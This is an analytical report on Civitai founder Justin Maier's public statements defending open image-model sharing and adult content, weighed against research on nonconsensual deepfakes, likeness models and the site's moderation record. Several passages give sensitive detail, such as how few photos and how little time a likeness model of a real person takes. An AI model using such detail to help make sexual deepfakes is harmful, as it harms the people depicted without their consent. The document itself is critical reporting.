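# Justin Maier's public statements on open image models and moderation at Civitai

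## Justin Maier, Civitai and the record of his statements

Justin Maier is a software developer in Boise, Idaho, and the founder and chief executive of Civitai, a website where people publish, download and try out AI models that make images. Civitai opened in November 2022, and within a year millions of hobbyists were using it. It has also drawn heavy criticism, chiefly from the technology news site 404 Media, for hosting tools that people use to make synthetic sexual images (deepfakes) of real people without their consent. Maier has defended the site in interviews and posts since 2023. Civitai has also issued company statements during that time, and these are easy to confuse with his own.

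By his own account, Maier was introduced to Midjourney, a commercial image generator that runs only on its maker's servers, by a friend in August 2022. Its speed and range of styles disappointed him, so he moved to Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had released in a form anyone could run on a home computer. People were training their own variants and sharing them on Reddit and Discord, and Maier thought there should be an easier place to browse them. He called the result, Civitai, "a passion project" in a December 2023 interview with Sharon Goldman for the technology outlet VentureBeat. AIPressRoom reprinted her article as *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*.

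His GitHub profile fits that story. He displays Civitai's code there, along with a tool that builds web forms automatically and an extension that brings Civitai's models into a program for running Stable Diffusion at home. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository for the site's code to October 11, 2022, weeks before the launch.

Maier told VentureBeat that the site opened with 50 models, roughly everything hobbyists had made in the previous three months, and that a year later users were adding 500 a day. He said it had 100,000 users in January 2023 and a million in March. The company had four people until June 2023 and 15 by December, when VentureBeat reported that the site had 10 million unique visitors a month. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million investment in the company, which the trade site Voicebot covered in *Stable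 Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023). 404 Media, the company's main critic, covered the same deal in *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*.

Later counts measure different things and do not form a single trend. Wikipedia's article *Civitai* gives 23.2 million monthly accesses by April 2024. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) analyses more than 40 million images and over 230,000 models from the site. Users would need about fifteen months to upload that many models at Maier's rate of 500 a day, so his figure is at least plausible. *Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade* (Civitai, October 2025) reports that the number of customers buying the site's currency fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September, after the company had lost card payments.

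### How the site works

Almost everything on Civitai builds on a base model, a general image generator such as Stable Diffusion whose weights anyone can download and adapt. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what picture the model produces for a given request. Retraining all of them takes a lot of computing power, so most hobbyists instead make a LoRA, a small add-on file that lets a base model produce one style, character, object or person.

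LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation. A base model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Training a LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the adapted model computes with W + BA. If W has a thousand rows and columns, it holds a million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000, half in B and half in A. That saving is why an amateur can train a LoRA, and why *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* could describe new models as ready after about an hour of processing. A likeness model is a LoRA or full model that reproduces the appearance of a particular real person. Civitai hosted likeness models until it banned them in May 2025.

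A visitor can download any of these files or use it to generate images on Civitai's own service, and much of the argument about Civitai concerns the difference. Civitai cannot see or block what people make with downloaded files on their own computers. It can filter requests made through on-site generation, which it says began in September 2023. A Civitai representative acknowledged to VentureBeat that someone could download a model of the actor Tom Cruise, load it into a generator with weaker filters and make images that Civitai forbids.

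On-site generation also exposes Civitai to pressure from its suppliers, who have no such control over model files already on users' disks. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how OctoML, which once supplied the computing for on-site generation, began to block some requests. Civitai told its users it was looking for another provider "who believes in the open source way".

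Users can buy or earn Buzz, a currency they spend on generation, training and rewards on the site. Yellow Buzz costs real money, and users can tip with it or trade it for services. Blue Buzz is free. Civitai's *Blue Buzz Adjustments* explains that new accounts receive some and that users earn more by viewing advertisements, but that they cannot transfer it or cash it out. In October 2025 the company added Green Buzz, which people buy by credit card on Civitai Green, a sister site without mature content (sexual or other adult material, also called NSFW, "not safe for work"). On the same day it stopped accepting Blue Buzz for mature images, though users could still spend it on training LoRAs.

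Users can spend Buzz on bounties, in which they request a model or image and pay whoever submits the chosen entry. Maier said the idea dated from December 2022, when people were already contacting each other on Discord and Patreon and offering tips for custom models. According to the company's representative, only the person who posted a bounty could see the entries. Anyone who wanted to publish the winning model had to supply at least three sample images, which went through the site's usual review. Critics objected most to bounties for models of real people's likenesses.

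Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's changelogs, shows that the site now offers video, 3D models and, from November 2026, paid commissions. Customers can hire a creator to make a LoRA or a music video, and Civitai holds their Buzz until they accept the work. The company now has two main addresses, civitai.com and civitai.red. A model can have a different title, description and cover on each, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's sales page, dates the split to April 2026 and describes civitai.red as hosting the full catalogue and the mature-content community and accepting only cryptocurrency.

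### What "open source" means in Maier's usage

Maier calls Civitai's users "an open source community of hobbyists", and a Civitai page on GitHub that he last edited in May 2024 describes the site itself as "open-source, free-to-use". The site's code is open source in the ordinary sense, since the company publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and change it. The term fits the models only loosely. They all have downloadable weights, and researchers often call such models open-weight to distinguish them from open-source ones. *Policy or Community?* (2026), a paper on model marketplaces, uses "open AI" as an umbrella term for both.

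A licence can still restrict what people do with weights they have downloaded. In July 2025 Stability AI changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit images made with its models. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would withdraw Stability's core models from on-site generation on July 30, a day before the new terms took effect. By October 2026 the generator on civitai.red carried an "SFW only" ("safe for work") badge on every base model whose licence forbids such images, and on the add-ons that depend on those models.

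Maier has also endorsed a much stricter standard. In June 2024 he signed an open letter launching the Open Model Initiative, a project to train and promote freely licensed models. His co-signatories were the heads of Invoke and Comfy Org, which make image-generation software, and of LAION, which publishes training data. A copy of the letter from Reddit lists them as Keirsey, comfyanonymous and colleagues. The Linux Foundation (2024), which took in the initiative that August, described its aim as models under irrevocable licences "without deletion clauses or recurring costs for access". LF AI & Data, the foundation's branch for AI projects, lists "true open source" among the initiative's criteria and defines it as a permissive licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, together with open and transparent development. A base model whose licence prohibits mature content does not meet this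 definition, because an approved licence may not limit what people use a work for. When Maier praises open source in an interview, he usually means that people can download the weights, adapt them and share the result, rather than the definition his own initiative adopted.

### Interviews, signed posts and company statements

The firmest evidence of Maier's views comes from his interviews. Sarah Perez covered Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Civitai for TechCrunch on November 14, 2023. Goldman's VentureBeat interview followed in December and contains his fullest defence of the site. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Goldman recalls that a public relations firm working for Civitai offered her an exclusive so that the company could give its side after 404 Media's reports. Her newsletter also includes a few remarks that she left out of the VentureBeat article.

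Maier appeared on two podcasts a year later. He discussed Civitai's plans for its creation tools on The AI XR Podcast's *This Week In XR October 10th, 2024* (2024). He then joined Maxfield Hulker on The TED AI Show's *Building an AI creator community* (2024), a 50-minute episode released on November 19 that covered open-source development, its risks, and the role of adult material in improving image models. Both programmes describe Maier as a co-founder, and The TED AI Show credits him and Hulker with creating Civitai. The Open Model Initiative letter lists him as "CEO & Founder", and Wikipedia's article names only him.

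All four appearances predate the dispute with payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for merchants under the rules of banks and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Civitai says the dispute began in January 2025. The interviews can show what Maier believed about openness and adult content before the pressure came, but not how he judged the rules that followed.

Fewer written texts appear under his name. He announced the 2023 investment in a blog post, from which Voicebot quoted his remark that people looking to collaborate on generative AI had "landed on Civitai to do just that". He also signed the Open Model Initiative letter, along with others. The GitHub page is weaker evidence because it went through four revisions, and the last person to edit it may not have written a given sentence.

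Company statements are words from Civitai or its staff that nobody can show to be Maier's own. For instance, Civitai's developer documentation calls the site "a labor of love from a small team", which sounds like the founder but has no named author. Civitai (2024) used the first person plural to announce its part in the Open Model Initiative. Company statements also include remarks by the unnamed representative who explained bounties to VentureBeat and by named employees such as Alasdair Nicoll.

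Civitai's statements are easily confused with Maier's own. VentureBeat reported that "less than 20% of the posted content" was what Civitai would rate PG-13 or above, and attributed the figure to the company. When 404 Media cited the figure, it wrote that Maier had argued it. He may well have done so, in that interview or elsewhere, but VentureBeat's article does not attribute the figure to him, so attributing it to him personally requires a better source.

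The problem is larger for 2025, because the best-known explanations of that year's rule changes come from posts on Civitai's site. 404 Media reported the main posts as they appeared, covering new content bans in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the loss of card payments in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and the end of likeness models in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The reporters attributed each announcement to the site, not to Maier.

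The hardest post to attribute is *Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade*, from October 13, 2025. Most of it uses "we", but at the central point the writer switches to the first person singular, with "Let me share what really happened" and later "here's what I learned". It then recounts nine months of failed negotiation with processors. The post reads like a chief executive's letter, and Maier is the obvious candidate. However, a mirrored copy has no byline or signature, and Hulker or a member of staff could have written in the same voice. The post is therefore best treated as a company statement. As chief executive, Maier is responsible for the position it takes, whoever wrote it.

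### Timeline

- August 2022: A friend introduces Maier to Midjourney.
- November 2022: Civitai opens with about 50 models.
- March 2023: The site reaches a million users, by Maier's count.
- September 2023: Civitai launches on-site generation.
- November 2023: Andreessen Horowitz leads a $5.1 million investment.
- December 2023: VentureBeat publishes its interview with Maier.
- June 2024: Civitai helps to found the Open Model Initiative.
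- October and November 2024: Maier appears on The AI XR Podcast and The TED AI Show.
- January 2025: Payment processors tell Civitai to remove all mature content or lose their services, according to the company.
- Spring 2025: Civitai bans depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes.
- May 2025: Civitai bans likeness models and, from May 23, stops taking card payments.
- July 30, 2025: Civitai withdraws Stability AI's core models from on-site generation.
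- October 13, 2025: Civitai Green becomes a separate site that accepts credit cards.
- April 2026: Civitai moves its full catalogue, including mature content, to civitai.red, according to Sogni.
- November 2026: Civitai introduces paid commissions.

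## Maier's case for open model sharing and for allowing adult content

In his interview with VentureBeat, Maier defended the decisions to let anyone publish and download models and to allow adult content among them. He linked the two because he believed people making pornography had helped improve image models for everyone else.

### Access for hobbyists

Maier argued that Civitai opened image generation to people other services left out. He placed it between "consumer-focused tools like Midjourney" and "enterprise-focused tools like Hugging Face". Midjourney is easy to use, but its customers cannot alter the model. Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models and datasets, offers the files but suits people who already understand them. Civitai, he said, was for hobbyists who wanted to "dive a little deeper" without having to master the underlying machine learning.

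In *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of how hosting sites govern AI models, Gorwa and Veale (2023) quote people on Reddit who found Civitai easier to use than Hugging Face and preferred it, even though both sites carried many of the same base models. Civitai showed large sample images beside each model, so visitors could quickly see what it produced. Gorwa and Veale cite an estimate that Civitai received 25 to 30 million visits a month in 2023, apparently more than Hugging Face.

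When Civitai joined the Open Model Initiative, it warned that without open tools, a few large corporations and their leaders could end up controlling generative AI.

However, easier access helps harmful users too. Gorwa and Veale point out that Civitai gave a stalker or former partner the means to make sexual images of an ordinary person, if they had enough photographs to train a model. Maier told Goldman that the bad actors were "such a small portion" of the site's users and were "making us an easy target". Civitai and its critics disagree about the figures behind his claim about their share of users.

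### Progress by volunteers

Maier also credited the hobbyists with technical progress, telling VentureBeat that they had "pushed the technology forward, perhaps even further than Stability", although Stability AI had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. The claim is plausible for adapting models, because a company has to choose which faults to fix, while thousands of hobbyists can each work on whatever bothers them, publish the result and build on whichever models other people like.

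A volunteer could make a LoRA in an hour because Stability had already paid to train the base model, and Stability could change the terms for the next one. It did so in 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the new terms introduced a monthly fee and limits on use, and that the founders of the Open Model Initiative cited the change when they explained their project. The founders wanted a base model that no company could withdraw.

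### The Open Model Initiative

When Civitai announced the initiative in June 2024, it said the models had to be open source, competitive with commercial ones, and "ethical". It explained "ethical" as dealing with "major, substantiated complaints" about the use of artists and other individuals without their consent.

A day after the launch, the initiative's team published answers to questions that explained this in more detail. The base model would not recognise the names of artists who had not consented well enough for a user to call up their style by name. It also would not reproduce the likenesses of people who had not consented, or produce sexual images of children. To prevent sexual images of children, the team planned as a general rule to keep all depictions of children, including innocent ones, out of the training data. The reasoning is that a model that has learned to draw both children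 and sex can combine them, even if its training data contained no abusive images.

The team did not intend to prevent adult content. It wanted a model that could produce a broad range of material, and people were free to add what they liked through further training, though they would be responsible for it. The team also announced that LAION, whose head had signed the launch letter, was ending its formal participation after community members raised concerns. The team gave these answers collectively, so they show the policy of the group Maier's company had joined rather than his own wording.

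The project has made little visible progress toward its main aim. In August 2024 the Linux Foundation said the initiative would release an early version of its model by the end of the year. Hugging Face's *Open Model Initiative* page lists six datasets and one model, SVQVAE, last updated in July 2025. The name suggests a component for compressing images, and the page lists no text-to-image model. LF AI & Data has since announced a "Phase II" under a new steering committee, with members from Tencent, New York University and elsewhere. The committee plans to work on fast training experiments, published training recipes and shared benchmarks. The announcement mentions neither Civitai nor a finished base model.

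This outcome counts against the stronger reading of Maier's claim about Stability. Hobbyists were very good at improving a base model, but this attempt to replace one, though backed by a foundation and several companies, fell far behind schedule.

### The spillover argument

Maier argues that pornography improved image models in general. He told VentureBeat that people training models for adult images were working "in ways that kind of transcend that use case". They wanted better faces, eyes, hands and genitals, and other users merged their models into new ones that drew ordinary people and anime characters better.

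The argument has a sound technical basis. An image model uses the same weights to draw a bare arm in a pornographic picture and in a holiday photograph, so training on one kind of picture can change how it draws the other. Art schools teach life drawing for a similar reason.

Merging spreads such changes further. Suppose two hobbyists train the same base model separately, one for portraits and one for anatomy, producing weights A and B. A third can combine them number by number as (1 − α)A + αB, where α is the share taken from B. With α at 0.3, the result is 70% portrait model and 30% anatomy model. Merging doesn't require the original training images, and a home computer can do it in minutes. It tends to work because both sets of weights are still close to their common starting point. After a few rounds, a model for fashion pictures may get its ability to draw hands from a pornographic model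 that its users have never heard of.

Maier was recalling what he had watched the community do and cited no measurements, so it is unclear how much this helped. A test of this would compare merged models with and without an adult model in their ancestry, using the same requests for hands and faces. Merging in an adult model may improve anatomy but also make the new model more likely to show women undressed when nobody asked for it.

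Maier also claimed that removing sexual images from training damages everything else a model generates. He said that if a model fails to capture penises properly, "fingers look funny now". His example was a version of Stable Diffusion that Stability had retrained from scratch after a backlash over nudity in its data. He said the new model "could not render good looking people".

He did not name the version, but his description fits Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability released in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Stability's documentation supports part of his account. The company trained 2.0 from scratch after using an automatic classifier to discard images it rated more than 10% likely to be unsafe. When Stability released version 2.1 a few weeks later, it acknowledged that the filter had sharply cut the number of people in the training data and made people harder to generate. It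 trained the model further with the cut-off raised to 98%.

So the decline was real, but Stability's explanation differs from Maier's. A filter that discards anything with a 10% chance of being unsafe will also remove many harmless pictures of people, such as swimmers and dancers. A model trained on fewer pictures of people will draw them worse, regardless of how much explicit material it was trained on. Stability's remedy still left out the images that the classifier was most certain were unsafe. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that converts a written request into numbers, which changed how the model responded to familiar prompts and may have caused some of the disappointment. The episode is good evidence against crude filtering, but much weaker evidence that a model must be trained on pornography to draw hands well.

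Later models complicate the claim further. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan et al. (2024) trained image generators on Creative Commons pictures, using a dataset less than 3% the size of LAION's. Human judges rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adult data, because Stable Diffusion 2 was also trained on filtered data. A better counterexample is FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in 2025. The company says it filtered several kinds of adult content out of the initial training data, and the model still draws people well.

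The release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024 gave Maier's argument some support. Users shared pictures of grotesquely malformed bodies and blamed the filtering of nudity, though nobody outside Stability could isolate the cause. On balance, his argument was reasonable for the models hobbyists had in 2022 and 2023, but it does not hold as a general rule, since a developer with enough suitable data can leave out pornography and still get anatomy right. The Open Model Initiative also considered some gaps in a model's knowledge worth accepting when it planned to exclude all images of children.

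Adult content came up again when Maier and Hulker appeared on The TED AI Show. In their summary of the episode, the producers wrote that it had played an "important role" in the evolution of the tools, and they also stressed the need for boundaries to keep users safe. The producers' wording cannot show whether either man had refined the argument. The summary of Maier's appearance on The AI XR Podcast does not mention adult content.

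### Timing and the parable of the weeds

Maier said he had known before the launch that people were using Stable Diffusion for pornography. Asked why he had not banned it, as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 did, he told VentureBeat that a ban risked "hampering the development of the community too early". Instead, he let visitors control what they saw.

Maier, who was raised Mormon, told Goldman that he did not much like pornography himself. He explained his decision to allow it with the parable of the weeds from the Gospel of Matthew, in which a master tells his servants to wait until the harvest to pull up the weeds in his field, because they would uproot the wheat as well. He said he valued having the community even when its members made things he would "prefer not to have on the site".

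The comparison works better for models than for pictures. Once people have merged an adult model into dozens of others, its contribution is hard to remove. Pictures are easier to separate. By late 2023 Civitai was already using Amazon's image-recognition software to label mature images, and Gorwa and Veale note that it required visitors to create an account before viewing them. Civitai could have stopped displaying such pictures without affecting any model. The remaining risk was that the people who made them would leave and Civitai would lose their skills.

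That risk is hard to measure. Midjourney grew quickly while banning adult content, but it does not depend on users to supply its models. Allowing adult content may also have driven some contributors away from Civitai. Gorwa and Veale quote a Reddit user who complained that the site had been "overrun by horny teenage boys" and wanted to stop using it.

The parable also ends with a harvest, when the weeds are separated from the wheat. "Too early" likewise suggests that a stricter policy might be right later, but Maier did not say when, or how he would know. In 2025, payment processors forced Civitai to decide whether to tighten its policy.

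### A light touch from government

Maier's published case on regulation consists of one remark to VentureBeat. He said he had met Utah Governor Spencer Cox the week before to discuss "a light touch" that would let the field develop while keeping the public safe. He did not say which rules he would accept.

Maier's position was milder than that of Marc Andreessen, co-founder of his leading investor, Andreessen Horowitz. A month before the firm's investment became public, Andreessen had published a manifesto that, as Gorwa and Veale describe it, attacked "trust and safety" and "risk management" as obstacles to innovation. Maier accepted public safety as a goal, but regulation was already light. The same study describes sites like Civitai as working in "a sort of regulatory vacuum", and American law protected hosts from liability for most of what their users posted. The best argument for leaving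 regulation light was that a company of 15 people could adapt faster than a legislature. Civitai's later conduct gives that argument limited support, because the company attributed its May 2025 ban on likeness models partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media.

### Models of real people

The arguments about anatomy do not justify hosting likeness models. A LoRA trained on one actor teaches a base model that actor's face. Merging it into other models makes the people they draw look more like him but does not improve the models. Allowing adult content also makes likeness models more dangerous, because users can combine LoRAs. If a base model draws nudity well, a user needs only a likeness LoRA to make a nonconsensual sexual deepfake. A site that wants to keep models that draw nudity well therefore has more reason not to host likeness models.

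Maier mentioned some benign uses of likeness models. Early hobbyists had worked out how to "put themselves into a model", and he described bounties as a way for model makers to build a reputation. The access argument also covers fan art and satire, which can need a recognisable face. Civitai's rules at the time prohibited showing real people in any sexual or suggestive way. His main defence was that people could ask the company to take a model down. He told VentureBeat that Civitai had removed a bounty for an Instagram influencer after she expressed distress to 404 Media, although she had never contacted the company. He also said Civitai was building a way for people to "claim their likeness". The published summaries of the 2024 interviews contain no further defence of likeness models from him or Hulker.

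Removal on request requires the person depicted to learn that the model exists and then ask for its removal. Learning of it was especially difficult with bounties, because the entries were private. Removal also does not affect copies that users have already downloaded. Gorwa and Veale quote a user who spent an hour saving celebrity models in case Civitai deleted them. The published version of their study adds that in April 2024 the company introduced Vault, a private storage feature advertised as keeping models accessible after they were deleted from the site.

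Maier said that artists could ask for removal too, but that Civitai had handled only five or six such requests because artists rarely got in touch. In Civitai's first months, a representative emailed an artist known as SamDoesArts, who had objected to a model imitating his style. The email, a company statement reproduced by Gorwa and Veale, told him that his complaint had inspired more imitations and announced a contest to choose the best. It also offered to work with him on an official model. An artist who had read the email might reasonably doubt that a removal request would help.

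### What an open host chooses to distribute

In their best reply to Maier, the critics accept much of what he said about open models. Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools with both good and harmful uses, and that even a conscientious host will find them hard to moderate. But they argue that the host still has decisions to make. A site can remove a model, require an account to download it, leave it out of search results and recommendations, or refuse to run it on its own servers. *Policy or Community?* similarly treats model marketplaces as intermediaries that support several stages of development and foster communities around them, so on both accounts Civitai did more than store files.

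Other open hosts have drawn such lines. In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a hateful message board, to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first proposed keeping the file available but turning off the features that let visitors try the model on the site. Staff then blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Hugging Face still let anyone share models after the block.

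GitHub, a closer comparison, kept a general face-swapping program online, which people could use for satire as well as abuse. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, software built to undress women in photographs. Gorwa and Veale criticise GitHub's rules as unclear and report that several copies were still on the site in 2023. Even so, GitHub had distinguished between a tool with many uses and one made for abuse. On the same grounds, Civitai could have kept its anatomy models while refusing models that combined a real person with sexual content. It could also have declined to host bounties targeting private individuals.

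Maier's strongest answer is that determined users would go elsewhere, and the surviving copies of DeepNude support this. But most people are not that determined, and by his own account Civitai's achievement was making models easy to find and use for people who would not otherwise have managed it. This applied to likeness models too.

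## The dispute over the scale of harm and the quality of moderation

In December 2023, Maier responded to 404 Media's reports by saying that most people used Civitai for harmless purposes, that anyone depicted on the site could have the material removed, and that the company's safety policies predated the press coverage. He and a company representative also described a review system meant to keep sexual images of real people off the site. Researchers have since published data relevant to these claims, and Civitai has released some figures.

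### How much of the site was mature

404 Media had reported that 60% of Civitai's content was NSFW. In the VentureBeat interview, which AIPressRoom reprinted, Maier objected to the use of figures from June 2023, when on-site generation was still in internal testing. VentureBeat added that the 60% came from 50,000 images, while users were by then generating 3 million a day. Civitai said that less than 20% of posted content would be rated PG-13 or above.

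Both percentages could in principle have been right, because they describe different material. Maier's objection implies that the 60% covered images made with the test version of the generator. VentureBeat's article does not define NSFW for that figure. The 20% covered what users had chosen to post. People post only a small fraction of what they generate, so the 3 million images a day do not enlarge the company's sample.

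Wagner and Cetinić collected data that can be used to check the company's figure. They used Civitai's public API to gather records of 40.6 million images posted between November 2022 and December 2024. Each record includes Civitai's own rating of the image (PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX). They counted everything above PG as NSFW, the same threshold as the company's "PG-13 or above".

| Source of the figure | Period | Images counted | Threshold | Share |
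|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, as VentureBeat describes it | June 2023 | 50,000, apparently from the test generator | "NSFW", undefined | 60% |
| Civitai, through VentureBeat | December 2023 | Posted content, number not given | PG-13 or above | Under 20% |
| Wagner and Cetinić | June 2023 | 251,083 posted | PG-13 or above | 50.5% |
| Wagner and Cetinić | December 2023 | 661,746 posted | PG-13 or above | 56.0% |
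| Wagner and Cetinić | December 2024 | 5,539,773 posted | PG-13 or above | 79.5% |

By this measure, the company's figure of 20% was far too low. The data from December 2023 include 370,372 images rated above PG, whereas 20% would be about 132,000. Civitai may have re-rated older images before the researchers collected them, but this would explain the gap only if it had raised nearly two-thirds of those 370,372 from PG. Missing data are also an unlikely explanation, because the records for 2024 cover 37.1 million images, or 93% of the number Civitai says users published that year. The company may have counted something else, such as only the images visitors saw under the default settings, but VentureBeat's article does not include the calculation.

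The share kept rising after the interview, and most of the increase came between January and July 2024. Wagner and Cetinić suggest a feedback loop in which Civitai's rewards and popularity rankings encouraged more such images. They cannot test this with their data, because stricter rules on other services could also have sent people who wanted adult images to Civitai.

Much of the content Civitai rates above PG is not pornography. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, reproduce Civitai's definitions, under which revealing clothing or light gore is enough for PG-13. They also ran OpenAI's moderation software on the sample images attached to bounties and compared the results with Civitai's ratings. Civitai rated 43% of the bounties R or above, while OpenAI's software flagged 31% of those with images. Much of the disagreement concerned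 images Civitai rated R.

Wagner and Cetinić acknowledge another source of error: automatic classifiers mislabel pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Women outnumbered men by about six to one in a sample of their images. Civitai's strictness and this bias both make the site look more pornographic than it was, but they don't justify the 20% figure if the company took it from the same ratings.

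### From mature images to misuse

Maier's main point was that the vast majority of users were LoRA enthusiasts who made fan fiction, anime, photorealistic pictures and fashion. The labels creators attach to their models partly support this, since Wagner and Cetinić found "character" on half of all models and "anime" on almost a third. An adult image of an invented character harms no identifiable person, so even an accurate count of mature images would not measure the abuse that 404 Media had reported.

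Likeness models are a better indicator. Wagner and Cetinić found 33,804 add-on files, about 15% of the total, that carried Civitai's flag for a real "person of interest". For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues instead collected every model tagged "Celebrity", after an initial check showed that nearly all such models imitated identifiable people. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Hawkins's team found nearly 35,000 likeness models, 96% of which depicted women, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

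Civitai counted 291.4 million downloads of all kinds in 2024 alone. If the two counts are comparable, likeness models probably made up no more than about 5% of downloads, which fits Maier's description of bad actors as a small portion of users. But if only one in a hundred of the 15 million likeness model downloads led to a sexual deepfake, that would still be 150,000 cases, and one file can produce any number of images. Nobody has measured the rate, because people make most of these images on their own computers.

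### Rules and enforcement

A Civitai representative explained the review system to VentureBeat. Software scanned each upload, tagged what it showed and identified the models used to make it. If the software found both a likeness model and suggestive or mature content, a human moderator reviewed the upload before it appeared. Civitai had a three-strikes policy for inappropriate content, but it immediately banned uploaders for violations involving minors. It also rewarded users with Buzz for reporting violations.

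Maier said that half the company's team worked on moderation, which would have been seven or eight people. A year later Civitai had 22 staff, and about 40% of them, or nine people, covered moderation, community work and content creation. The number of images posted each day rose over the same period from about 21,000 to 179,000 in Wagner and Cetinić's data, so software must have handled most of the increase.

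The company conceded that none of this reached downloaded files. That limit matters more because enforcement on the site was not thorough. In 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, the reporter describes seeing nonconsensual sexual images on Civitai, on its Discord server and elsewhere. A summary of the study by Hawkins's team, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that many likeness models carried tags such as "porn" or "nude". Civitai could have found those models by searching its catalogue for likeness models with sexual tags.

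In its 2024 transparency report, an unsigned company statement, Civitai gave these totals for the year:

- Users submitted 586,800 reports, and moderators acted on 338,500 of them, or 58%.
- Civitai removed 730,000 images, equal to 1.8% of those published.
- It removed 4,500 models, equal to 1.4% of those published.
- It banned 17,500 users, a figure that includes bots.

Civitai did a lot of moderation by these totals, but they don't measure how well it worked. Leaving aside mistaken removals, the removal rate is the share of images that break the rules multiplied by the share of those that moderators catch. A rate of 1.8% could mean that 2% of images broke the rules and moderators caught 90% of them, or that 18% broke the rules and moderators caught 10%. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check a random sample of the images that stayed up.

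The figure for models is harder still to interpret, because it combines rule-breaking models, duplicates and those removed at the request of a person depicted. Civitai also did not report how many of the 291.4 million downloads were of models it later removed. The figure counts a model removed after 10,000 downloads the same as one rejected on the first day, although the later removal achieves much less.

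Civitai gave separate child safety figures to Thorn, a child-protection organisation, which published them without verifying them. By January 2025 the company reported that it had detected more than 252,000 prohibited requests to its generator and had removed 183 models optimised for making sexual abuse images of children. The removals were retroactive, so the models had already passed whatever checks applied at upload.

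Wagner and Cetinić examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and read the captions paired with the training pictures, where the files still contained them. About 5.6% of the models with readable captions included tags that usually denote sexualised drawings of minors. Many hobbyists use software that writes captions automatically, so a tag does not prove what a picture showed or what the creator intended. But a moderator who looks only at a model's sample images will not see the tags, so such models could get through moderation.

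### Recourse for the people depicted

Maier's point that few people asked for removal is reassuring only if the people depicted knew about the models. Wagner and Cetinić's attempt to identify them shows why many probably did not. They extracted names from the titles of likeness models and asked three language models who each person was. They kept a result only if at least two of the three agreed on the name and country, and all three agreed on gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the most common, and adult performers were the second largest group among the women.

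The method misses people whom language models don't recognise, including nearly everyone without a public career. These people are the least likely to have an agent or lawyer watching for misuse of their image. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one bounty for a private person with no significant presence online. The influencer targeted by a bounty that Civitai later removed told the reporters she did not know what she could do about it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, someone can train a likeness LoRA in 15 minutes on an ordinary computer with as few as 20 pictures, so a private person's social media account may supply enough.

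Civitai has not published a separate count of likeness requests. It removed 4,500 models in 2024. Even if every removal had followed such a request, that would be only about one for every two people on Wagner and Cetinić's list. The number removed on request must be lower, since the total includes duplicates and other violations.

Maier said a tool would let people claim their likeness, which could have made takedown requests easier. The 2024 report mentions takedown requests but not the tool, and it is unclear whether Civitai ever released it. Civitai's ban on likeness models in May 2025 removed much of the need for it.

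### Policies before the press, filters after it

Maier told VentureBeat that Civitai's safety policies predated 404 Media's reports. He said the company had opened a new safety centre on its website to make the policies easier to find, not in response to the coverage. 404 Media acknowledged in its investigation that Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, which supports Maier's claim about the main rule.

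On December 5, 2023, 404 Media published leaked messages from OctoML, then Civitai's computing supplier. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) summarises them. OctoML staff were alarmed by one of Civitai's most downloaded models. Its creator had labelled it fairly safe for work, but they wrote that it produced images that someone could categorise as child pornography.

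404 Media reported that Civitai added two safeguards to its generator the same day. The first blocked requests that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. When the reporters tested it two days later, it blocked requests for some celebrities, but the generator still produced sexual images of others. The second was an embedding, a small file that changes how a model responds to a request. Civitai applied it automatically to any request with a mature theme, to steer the model away from drawing children.

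By that evening Civitai had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. If it had started that day, and users were generating about 3 million images a day, then nearly half of all requests had a mature theme. The count may include earlier use, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the 60% figure for generated images was more accurate than Maier's criticism implied.

Civitai may already have been working on these safeguards, since it had previously offered a similar embedding as an option. It declined to comment for 404 Media's article. But on-site generation had been open since September, and for about three months users could request sexual images of celebrities without this filter. Maier's claim therefore holds for the written rules but not for the tools that enforced them.

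Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML at first indicated it would keep working with Civitai and installed its own filter that blocked explicit images. By Saturday, December 9, OctoML had ended the relationship, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI". A Civitai community manager told users that OctoML's filter was very conservative and would probably block safe images too. Civitai encouraged users to complain to OctoML, and said it had found a possible replacement and that NSFW generation could return within a day.

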